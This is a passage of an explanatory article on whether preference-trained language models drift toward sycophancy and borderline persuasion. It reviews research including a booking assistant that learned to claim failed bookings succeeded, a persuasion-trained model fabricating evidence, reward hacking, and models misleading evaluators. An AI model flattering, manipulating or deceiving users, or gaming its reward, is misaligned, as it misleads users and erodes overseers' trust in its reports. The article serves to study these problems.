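# Whether preference-trained language models drift toward borderline persuasion

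## What drift toward borderline persuasion would mean, and how to tell it from rater error

In preference training, developers collect judgments about which replies are better, then adjust a language model (a program that writes text by predicting what comes next) to produce more replies like those. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The method assumes that approval is a fair sign of quality, and that assumption is weaker when a reply influences the person rating it. People can approve a reply that influenced them in a way they would object to if they understood it, and training on such approval would make that influence more common. A narrower possibility is that training pushes models toward borderline persuasion, which is influence that careful, informed people cannot agree to call either manipulative or legitimate. Evidence for the first possibility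 can easily be mistaken for evidence for the second, although giving raters better information would correct only the first.

### From a rater's choice to a changed model

Preference training starts with a model that can already follow a user's request. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a paid annotator, a user of the finished product, or another model standing in for either. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several versions of this step. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers one reply, on an eight-point scale, and developers then reduce the rating to a choice of one reply over the other. Some products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. Lambert points out that the winning reply only has to beat the alternative, so a rater who must choose between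 two pushy replies still picks a winner. He also observes that sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users beyond what accuracy supports) often lies outside the criteria that annotators receive.

Developers next train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score r, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

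P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that goes with the textbook, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length as parts of this single score, along with the annotator's psychology and the framing of the comparison. A buyer's thumbs-up affects the score in the same way whether the buyer weighed the reasons or missed the catch.

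Training then raises the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the language model writes 16 replies to each prompt and the reward model scores them all. An update then makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. With enough training, this produces text that scores well but reads badly. One of the paper's models, trained only on a reward for creative writing, ended up putting the word "galactic" into almost every story.

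A common restraint is a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the whole objective as

average reward − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β stands for optimization pressure, that is, how strongly training favours high-scoring replies over what the starting model would have written. The ideal solution is simple to state: take each reply's probability under the starting model, multiply it by e^(βr), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a tenth of the starting model's replies hurry the user toward a decision, and each of these scores one point higher than the rest. At β = 1 the share of hurrying replies rises to about 23%, and at β = 3 to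 about 69%. Drawing many drafts and keeping the one with the best score produces a similar tilt with no training at all.

Shapira and colleagues prove from this formula that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the weight e^(βr) among the starting model's replies. They conclude that optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one. If the starting model never hurries anybody, or always does, the share of replies that hurry people cannot change. The proof concerns an ideal optimum, which real training does not match exactly. Baldo and colleagues found that patterns their reward model favoured also spread into the trained model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

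Preference models are used somewhat less than they were a few years ago. Baldo and colleagues note that the standard for mathematics and code is now a reward that a program can verify, such as a unit test. Preference models remain useful for open-ended work that no program can check, such as counselling and creative writing. Advice to a hesitant buyer is also open-ended.

### Rejection on reflection and lasting disagreement

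Suppose someone asks an assistant which of two washing machines to buy. The reply praises the more expensive machine for its quiet motor but leaves out that its maker no longer sells spare parts. The buyer assumes parts are available and gives a thumbs-up. Six months later the machine breaks down, and the buyer learns about the parts and withdraws the approval. This is rejection on reflection, in which a rater withdraws approval after learning the facts, seeing the outcome or having time to think. It is also rater error, because the approval rested on a mistake about a checkable fact. The two usually occur together, but a buyer who realises a week later that they chose a machine because the assistant complimented their taste may withdraw approval without having been wrong about any facts.

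In another version of the story, the reply correctly gives the spare-parts problem, the price and the running costs. It then adds that the buyer has spent three weeks comparing machines, that the sale ends tonight, which is true, and that it is time to stop looking and order. If ten careful people who knew everything about the machines and the buyer read this exchange, some would probably call the last remark good advice for an indecisive buyer, and others would call it pressure. More facts would not settle the disagreement, because they already have all of them. A case is borderline in the strict sense only when informed judges disagree or hesitate over whether the influence is manipulative.

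Written definitions of manipulation don't clearly settle such cases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The end of the sale is a relevant fact, but if mentioning it persuades the buyer, it does so partly by making them hurry. The study counts a false sense of urgency as a manipulative cue, but in this case the sale really is ending.

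They also separate process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's deliberation regardless of the result, from outcome harm, a change of belief or behaviour that goes against the person's interest. This distinction limits what people can learn by reflecting afterwards. A buyer who is delighted with a washing machine knows that no outcome harm occurred, but still knows very little about whether the sales push was fair.

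Not every disagreement marks a borderline case, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts annotators' answers into those with no preference behind them, preferences constructed on the spot, measurement artifacts, and genuine preferences. Answers with no preference behind them tend to change when the same person sees the same item again, and constructed preferences tend to change with the wording. Artifacts can be stable. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may answer consistently for months. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a better instrument to fix this. That remedy is arguably limited for a word like "manipulative", which is vague in large part because competent speakers draw the line in different places. A sharper questionnaire can clear up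 misunderstandings, but if it removes the whole dispute, it may do so only by stipulating an answer.

### Three explanations and four tests

After preference training, a model might put more pressure on its users than people think it should. The first explanation is rater error: raters approved the pressure because they lacked information, and training reinforced it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several sources of faulty feedback, including that people rate a reply before its bad effects appear and cannot see everything the system does.

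In boundary-seeking, by contrast, training penalises clear violations but still rewards influence, so behaviour shifts into forms that the standard does not clearly cover. The term describes this shift and does not imply that the model intends it.

The third explanation is that the model had the habit before preference training. Text written by people contains plenty of salesmanship, and a model trained on it may pressure users before any rater has seen a reply. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still somewhat unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the earlier training data. A study that measures only the finished model cannot rule out this explanation. It can also be true alongside the other two, since preference training needs some existing habit to amplify, according to the analysis by Shapira and colleagues.

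In their pure forms the three explanations differ on four tests.

| Test | Rater error | Boundary-seeking | Earlier habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does informing the raters remove the reward? | Yes, or most of it | No: informed raters stay split, and part of the reward survives | Ratings may change, but the habit never depended on them |
| Does forbidding one form make a neighbouring form grow? | Only if the same ignorance protects the neighbour | Yes, in forms that the standard leaves unclear | No: the neighbour keeps its old rate |
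| Do unclear forms grow more than clear violations? | Not as such: growth follows whatever raters fail to notice | Yes | Neither grows |
| Do informed judges still disagree? | No: they reject the reply | Yes | Either answer fits |

An experiment with 488 people shows that information, the subject of the first test, can greatly change how people respond to advice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had participants seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that named each manipulative tactic, highlighted the wording and disclosed the hidden incentive. Their beliefs shifted 78% less toward the model's objective than those of the other participants, and they judged the advice more biased and less actionable. But the experimenters chose the objective, so it did not come from preference training, and nobody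 trained a model on the revised opinions. The interface also gave participants a verdict along with the facts, by labeling sentences as manipulative. A cleaner version would disclose only the facts, such as the missing spare parts or a commission on the sale, and leave the judgment to the rater. Hindsight feedback, a rating that someone gives after seeing what followed from the advice, comes closer to this.

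The most suggestive case for the second test is a simulated booking assistant in experiments by Williams and colleagues. When its booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. After a filter on the training data stopped the lies, the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Either drift or rater error could explain this shift from a clear violation to a murkier one, because the simulated user could not see the failed tool call in either case and so could not penalize the model for hiding it. Telling the two explanations apart would require raters who can see the failure.

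In a study by Baldo and colleagues, a second model read a sample of replies every five training steps, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and wrote penalties against them. In clinical counselling this produced 20 penalties over 200 steps. The rarer habits vanished within a few steps, the most common persisted at low rates, and the list of active penalties tended to grow. Despite the growing list, a comparison with a model trained without penalties does not support the idea that a new habit replaced each suppressed one. At the end of training, replies contained on average fewer than two of the listed habits with penalties and more than four without. This count would miss any replacement habit that no penalty described. Some of the listed habits, such as opening a reply with "Okay", also have little to do with persuasion.

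Evidence on the third test comes from persuasion training, which rewards a model for changing stated beliefs and not for pleasing a rater. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to play prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model argues from a fixed list of evidence before a simulated juror, and its reward is almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. When nothing was forbidden and the juror started at 10%, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six over a hundred training steps. Inventing evidence is as clear a violation as any in persuasion, so this result is evidence against the idea that optimization inherently favors unclear violations. It doesn't test boundary-seeking, which requires a penalty on clear violations.

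Wei and colleagues added such a penalty, covering eleven kinds of misconduct. It cut the number of kinds per game by 56.7% in one model and 55.3% in the other. Most of the drop was in coercive forms, which include threats and social punishment. Distortive forms, such as misrepresentation, were harder to remove. This doesn't establish that the remaining misconduct was mainly unclear cases. Shading the evidence is harder to judge than threatening a juror, but the distortive group also includes outright false information, and the penalty applied to all eleven kinds. To settle this, an experimenter would have to grade the forms by clarity beforehand and penalise only the clear ones.

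The fourth test requires that people disagree about manipulation, and they do. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated 17 conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale and gave the same rating to 35.3% of them. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students judged whether dialogues contained manipulation, and their Fleiss' kappa, a related measure, was 0.429. Agreement was weakest in *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), where annotators compared replies for manipulation. Their pairwise agreement was 0.59, slightly below the 0.60 expected of raters who shared the same overall leaning but judged independently.

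Low agreement of this sort may reflect vagueness, but it may equally reflect haste, thin context or different readings of the instructions. These annotators worked from the text of the exchanges without knowing how things turned out. An agreement figure for a whole dataset also doesn't show which replies people disagree about. The fourth test therefore requires informed judges, and compares how much they disagree about the replies that training made more common with how much they disagree about the starting model's replies.

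### A vague penalty in numbers

Vagueness alone does not imply boundary-seeking, because a model trained against a blurred line can settle outside the blurred region. The toy calculation below shows this, though it is this reference's own and is not evidence about any real model.

Let m be the pressure in a reply, from 0 (none) to 10 (relentless). Each unit of pressure earns one unit of reward, and an objection from the rater costs ten. The expected reward is then

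m − 10 / (1 + e^(−(m − 5)/s))

Without the factor of 10, the fraction 1/(1 + e^(−(m − 5)/s)) is the probability that a rater objects. It passes 50% at m = 5 for any value of s, which measures how vague the standard is. When s is small, nearly all raters start objecting at the same level of pressure. When s is large, some object to very little pressure and others tolerate a great deal.

| Vagueness s | Pressure with the highest reward | Raters who object there |
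|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4.5 | 1% |
| 1 | about 2.9 | 11% |
| 3 | 10, the maximum | 84% |

When the standard is sharp, the best reply sits just under the line and almost nobody objects. When the standard is somewhat blurred, the best reply is gentler, because objections begin to outweigh the benefit of added pressure sooner. When it is blurred further, to s = 3, reward keeps rising as pressure increases to 10. Objections then grow so slowly that each extra unit of pressure adds more reward than it takes away, even while most raters object. In all three cases, either a small minority or a large majority of raters objects to the best reply, rather than about half. At s = 2, reward has two peaks, one at a pressure near 3.1 and a higher one at 10, so training that starts at low pressure and moves in small steps could stop at the lower peak.

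Where training ends up depends not only on vagueness but also on the reward for pressure, the penalty for an objection, where training starts and what the raters know. Keep s = 1, but suppose that missing information makes raters more tolerant and moves the midpoint of their objections from 5 to 7. The best pressure becomes about 4.9. Only 11% of these raters object to it, while 48% of informed raters, whose midpoint is still 5, would object. Ordinary rater error has moved the model almost exactly to the point where informed judges split. Informing the raters would bring the optimum back to 2.9, so disagreement among judges cannot establish boundary-seeking until someone has also run the first test.

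## Agreement with the user: the sycophancy studies

Researchers have measured sycophancy since 2022 and usually attribute it to preference training. Most of their experiments use questions with known answers, so they mainly concern rater error. Newer studies examine replies that approve of something the user did, for instance in a quarrel with a friend. Quarrels rarely have a known correct answer, so these studies are more directly relevant to borderline persuasion.

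### The first measurements

Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) used multiple-choice tests in which a user states a view on politics, philosophy or language research and then asks the model a question about the same subject. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez's group found that large base models, which have learned only to predict text, already tended to agree with the user, and that RLHF neither strengthened nor removed the tendency. Shapira and colleagues also cite the group's work as evidence that sycophancy rises with model size.

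Later tests of base models gave conflicting results. According to Yao and colleagues, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion or more parameters. It increased with model size, and increased further with instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good replies. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

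In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) moved from multiple choice to more ordinary requests, testing five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, in Llama 2. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also often repeated the wrong poet's name when a user misattributed a famous poem and asked for an analysis, although they could identify the right poet when asked directly.

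### What raters chose

Sharma and colleagues then examined whether people's choices could explain these habits. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public set of helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict from these descriptions which reply the rater had picked. The model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

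No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful replies, so the effect of training on sycophancy depends on whether agreement or accuracy counts for more when the two conflict.

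To create that conflict, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty. For each one, they compared a persuasive, sycophantic reply that agreed with the misconception against two corrections, one that only said the claim was wrong and one that also explained why. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

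The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement. People wrote the plain corrections without details, whereas each sycophantic reply was the one that another reward model scored highest among 4,096 drafts. Much of the gap could come from polish and detail, and adding an explanation to the correction reversed the result on most misconceptions.

Five crowd workers compared each pair of replies, one an explained correction and the other sycophantic. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers had no way to check facts, so their wrong choices are a clear case of rater error. Because they had not stated the misconceptions themselves, Sharma and colleagues expected them to be more reliable than users rating replies to their own mistaken claims.

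Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers drew up to 32 drafts from an older model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the chosen drafts were less likely to repeat a user's misattribution of a poem or accept a user's wrong suggestion. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, biased feedback and repeated misattributions both increased. The two methods used different starting models and prompts, so the same kind of sycophancy could decrease under one and increase under the other, even with the same reward model.

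Selection sometimes reduced sycophancy, but by less than it could have. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the reward model read, the replies it selected were less sycophantic than those it selected without the request. In another test, they instructed a model to write sycophantic replies about the hardest misconceptions and picked the best of 4,096 drafts. About 75% of the replies that Claude 2's reward model picked were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

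### What was there before preference training

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues inferred that the original training text and supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies, had probably contributed. They added that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained.

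Yao and colleagues tracked sycophancy through training more closely. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 saved versions of models from five open families, ranging from base models to finished assistants. Some prompts included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", attributed to the user, a professor or a stranger who is usually wrong. In other runs, the user objected after the model answered.

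Their main refinement was to separate how far a claim moves a model from how strongly the model already favoured its answer. Suppose a base model favours the right answer over B by one unit of log-odds, and the finished assistant favours it by five. A claim that moves both models two units toward B will change only the base model's answer. Counting changed answers would therefore make the assistant look more independent, although the claim influenced both models equally. The later stages of training did increase the favoured answer's lead, by a factor of between two and twenty.

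After allowing for this, the researchers found two tendencies with different origins. Every base model already shifted its answers toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted them further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons between sentences and tested them on four datasets in each model family. The effect had the same direction in the base and finished models in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this shift hardly counts as deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half the effect of the professor's statement.

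The tendency to give up an answer under pressure appeared later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the answers they held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. If the reply named an alternative, the models with further training switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had originally answered correctly.

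This evidence points to training after the base model, but not to preference training in particular. In the Tülu 3 family, the version with only supervised finetuning gave in to the user most often, and preference training then lowered the rate. In the OLMo 2 family, the rate rose at every stage. Other work from 2026 that Yao and colleagues cite is also divided. One group found that this kind of capitulation grows mainly during preference training, while another found that small base models abandon about half their answers after a bare challenge.

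The study dates from October 2026, but its models are much older, and most have seven or eight billion parameters. It also uses only the first letter of each answer, so it does not cover assistants that reason at length before replying.

### When training makes agreement grow

The proof by Shapira and colleagues that a behaviour grows exactly when it correlates with the weight e^(βr) explains how the same kind of training can increase sycophancy in one place and reduce it in another. Take one prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let g equal 1 for a reply that agrees with it and 0 for a reply that does not. At optimization pressure β, the ideal result of training changes the share of agreeing replies by

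change = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and the average both run over the starting model's replies to that prompt. Because g has only two values, the formula simplifies to

change = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

where p is the starting share of agreeing replies, M₁ is the average weight among them and M₀ is the average weight among the rest.

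Suppose 30% of the starting model's replies agree with a false belief and score 0.5, while the other 70% correct it and score 0. Each correction has a weight of 1 at any pressure β. At β = 1, each agreeing reply has a weight of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Agreement has a total weight of 0.30 × 1.65, or about 0.49, against 0.70 for corrections, so its share rises to 41%. At β = 4, each agreeing reply has a weight of e^2, or about 7.39, and the share rises to 76%.

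The factor p(1 − p) keeps the change small when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of reply. If only 1% of the starting model's replies had agreed with the user, the same score advantage would raise the share to just 7% at β = 4.

Small preferences can still matter. In the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, no single feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred above about 56%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 56% chance corresponds to a lead of roughly 0.24 points, which at β = 4 would multiply the odds of an agreeing reply by about 2.6.

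At weak pressure, only the average scores of agreeing replies and corrections matter. As pressure increases, the highest-scoring replies in each group count for more, and the direction of the change can reverse. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are mild and beat a correction in 60% of comparisons, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. The fawning replies pull the average score of agreeing replies below that of corrections, so very weak pressure slightly reduces agreement. But if 30% of replies agree at the start, pressure of β = 1 raises that share to about 37%. Fawning replies almost disappear, while mild ones grow from 27% to 37% of the output.

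These numbers are invented, but they show how boundary-seeking could arise from the covariance formula alone. Raters penalise blatant sycophancy and slightly favour the mild form, so training replaces blatant replies with mild ones. But if informed judges would reject the mild replies too, this would still be rater error.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the score back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction can give agreement an advantage. When the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, it gives agreement a higher average score if agreement's average log-odds of winning those comparisons are positive. The researchers suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. A rater may find it more supportive or less embarrassing for the user, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and think the agreeing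 reply is correct.

A fact-check would remove the second reason but not necessarily the first. If shared beliefs matter a great deal, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since that person is sure to hold the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. If they are right, ratings from users of a finished product would favour sycophancy more than ratings from hired annotators.

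The test for a tilt toward agreement in real reward models used questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model generated 128 replies, with instructions to agree with the user in 64 and to correct the user in the other 64. Three public reward models then scored the replies. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The proportion was similar across the three reward models, the largest of which has about seven billion parameters.

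Next they grouped the prompts by whether agreement had scored higher and had a different model answer them. They drew several drafts for each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of drafts grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The answering model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

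The test confirms that a tilt measured on one model's replies predicts what happens to another model's replies. But it used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to choose the replies, so some match between the two was likely. A more serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their instructions told the model to support the user's view without admitting any doubt. A reward model may favour the confident, encouraging style of such replies as well as their agreement, so the 30–40% figure could be too high. Commercial developers also use larger reward models trained on private data, and these models may have a different tilt.

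As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the example with a 0.5-point advantage, subtracting 0.5 from the score of every agreeing reply keeps the share of agreeing replies at 30%. They have not tried this in full training, though they cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing among drafts. A developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement. The researchers warn that a model can convey agreement through selective framing, which is hard to tell from neutrality. If the penalty caught only open agreement, training could still increase softer forms of endorsement.

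### Whether the bias is structural

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper with no new experiments, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that more preference data cannot solve the problem. In his account, a reply's quality depends on accuracy, tone, detail and other factors, each of which depends on the rest and on the user's situation, but a choice between two replies reduces all of this to one bit of information. A model can still learn to agree with the user from that bit, because agreement is simple and correlates with perceived quality. He concludes that sycophancy is built into training on positive preferences, and that developers should instead teach models what is wrong with a reply, since errors form a finite list that people can check one by one.

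The measurements support part of this argument. Shapira and colleagues agree that sycophancy comes from the raters' preferences rather than from a fault in how reward models learn them, so more comparisons of the same kind would reproduce the same tilt. But on most of their prompts the tilt favoured correction, which is hard to explain if asking people which reply is better inevitably rewards agreement. Their theory also implies that training would reduce agreement if raters who knew the facts chose corrections by a wide enough margin.

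Quan Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly on written principles, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. The study's main results give little support to that ranking. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on nearly every question, and GPT-4 resisted users' suggested answers better than the other assistants did.

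A list of prohibitions works well for errors such as naming the wrong capital of Germany, but excessive validation is a matter of degree. People who agree that a model should not flatter may still disagree about whether a particular compliment is flattery. Quan Cheng accepts that qualities such as helpfulness and tone may be hard to express as negative rules, but does not discuss prohibitions that are themselves vague, such as "do not manipulate the user."

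### Approval of the user's conduct

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A model can do this while contradicting what the user wrote, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

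The researchers gave 11 models three kinds of prompt and counted how often the replies endorsed the user's action. On 3,027 requests for general advice, the models' average endorsement rate was 48% higher than human advisers' rate of 39%. On 6,560 statements describing problematic acts, including lying and forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The third set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had decided against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case in which someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer said that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o's reply called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and described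 the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The 51% is hard to interpret by itself. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with the writer half the time. The figure shows that models often side with the writer when readers did not. But because the correct verdict was the same for every post, revealing a bias toward the user would require a comparison with posts where readers supported the writer. The advice requests give better evidence of such a bias because they compare the models' answers with those of human advisers.

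These measurements of commercial assistants are among the more recent, but they date from March to August 2025 and cover models that included GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so newer assistants may behave differently. The version of GPT-4o tested predates the update that drew public complaints about flattery. The study also tested only finished models, so we cannot tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from preference training.

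Three experiments with 2,405 people measured the effects on users. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described by a writer whom readers had blamed, then read a reply that either approved or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight rounds.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
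|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received approval with people who received criticism. A friendlier style made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from an AI.

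Participants also preferred the approving replies. In the live chat, they rated the quality of those replies 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. Training with a reward model built on ratings like these would probably favour approval of the user's conduct, although nobody in these experiments trained a model on the ratings.

In the live chat, the researchers instructed one model to treat the participant's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as unacceptable. The effects therefore measure the difference between talking to an approving model and a disapproving one, not how much the approving model influenced people compared with a balanced conversation or none at all. A later experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), offered people a choice of sycophantic, neutral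 and challenging models, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. That is well above the third that random choice would give, so the sycophantic model's appeal is not just relief at avoiding criticism.

### How close this comes to borderline persuasion

This kind of validation is closer to borderline persuasion than agreement with a wrong answer is, but these studies do not establish that it is borderline. Persuasion is borderline only when people disagree about whether a reply influenced the user unfairly. For the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose cases where readers agreed that the writer was wrong. They chose more ambiguous situations for the live chat, but the ambiguity was about how the participants had behaved, not about whether the replies influenced them unfairly.

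In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and concluded that the field does not evaluate how people perceive the replies, although sycophancy by nature happens to a person. Cheng and colleagues partly address this objection, since they asked participants about quality, trust and objectivity. But a high quality rating does not show whether the same person, or an informed observer, would call the reply manipulative.

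Suppose a user invites everyone in the office except one colleague to a birthday party, then asks an assistant whether that was wrong. The assistant replies that people may choose their own guests and that setting boundaries takes courage. Both remarks are defensible and would pass a fact-check, but the reply never mentions how the colleague will feel. Some careful readers would call it reasonable support for someone who worries too much, while others would say it encouraged the user to stop thinking about the colleague.

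However, the user may be missing information. The assistant has heard only one side of the story, and so has anyone who rates its reply from the conversation alone. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that the approving model mentioned the other person and that person's point of view significantly less often than the critical model did. A rater who read the other person's account might withdraw approval, in which case much of the apparent vagueness would be rater error.

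Participants in the live chat were also mistaken about the adviser itself. They described the approving model as objective or unbiased about as often as other participants described the critical one that way, although the researchers had instructed the approving model to take the user's side whatever the user had done. In the experiment that labelled replies as human or AI, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. Telling participants about the instruction would correct the belief that the adviser is objective, and is a different kind of disclosure from telling them that it is an AI. In the live chat, the researchers explained the instruction only after participants had given their ratings. Asking for the ratings again after the explanation would have directly tested rejection on reflection.

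The downsides of approval may also appear too late for a rater to consider them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people assigned to the sycophantic model reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, although they did not spend less time with others. The difference was linked to a narrowing gap between how well understood they felt by the AI and by other people. A user who knew about this effect might rate the model lower, or might decide that feeling understood was worth it. If informed users disagreed, better information would not remove the reward for sycophancy.

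The best place to look for boundary-seeking may be the replies that Cheng and colleagues set aside. Human annotators could reliably tell open approval from open disapproval, but not implicit endorsement from neutrality. The main results for general advice and problematic acts therefore count only replies that took an explicit position. For the advice requests, this left a median of 885 usable replies per model out of 3,027. According to the preprint, models still endorse actions much more often than humans when the other replies are included. To learn whether preference training increases the unclear replies, researchers would have to count them separately before and after training and ask informed judges what they think of them.

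## Wrong answers that evaluators approve: the reading and programming experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used only tasks with known correct answers so that they could count how often people approved a wrong one. They found that preference training raised people's approval of a model's work with little gain in its accuracy. The machine-learning conference ICLR published the study in 2025. That December, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argued that much of the result may come from faults in the training setup. The dispute is mainly about whether the experiment resembles ordinary preference training.

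### Three scores for one output

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores the same output can receive. True correctness is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. Human judgment is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training proxy is an automatic score, such as a reward model's, that stands in for human judgment because asking a person to judge every draft would cost too much.

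A model can exploit a proxy without fooling anybody. One earlier summarization model learned to score well on an automatic measure by writing summaries that people could barely read. Wen and colleagues expected a proxy that imitates human judgments to cause a worse problem. If hurried readers fall for a confident argument, the proxy may reward confident arguments too, and a model trained on it may then fool readers who had no part in its training. They call this U-Sophistry, with the U for "unintended", because the developers do not mean the output to mislead.

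### The tasks and the training

The reading questions come from QuALITY, a dataset built on passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Wen and colleagues kept two of each question's four answer options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had determined which answer was correct. The programming problems come from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 unit tests each. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the result, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

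For the reading task, the researchers trained models against two proxy reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments about such passages. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply.

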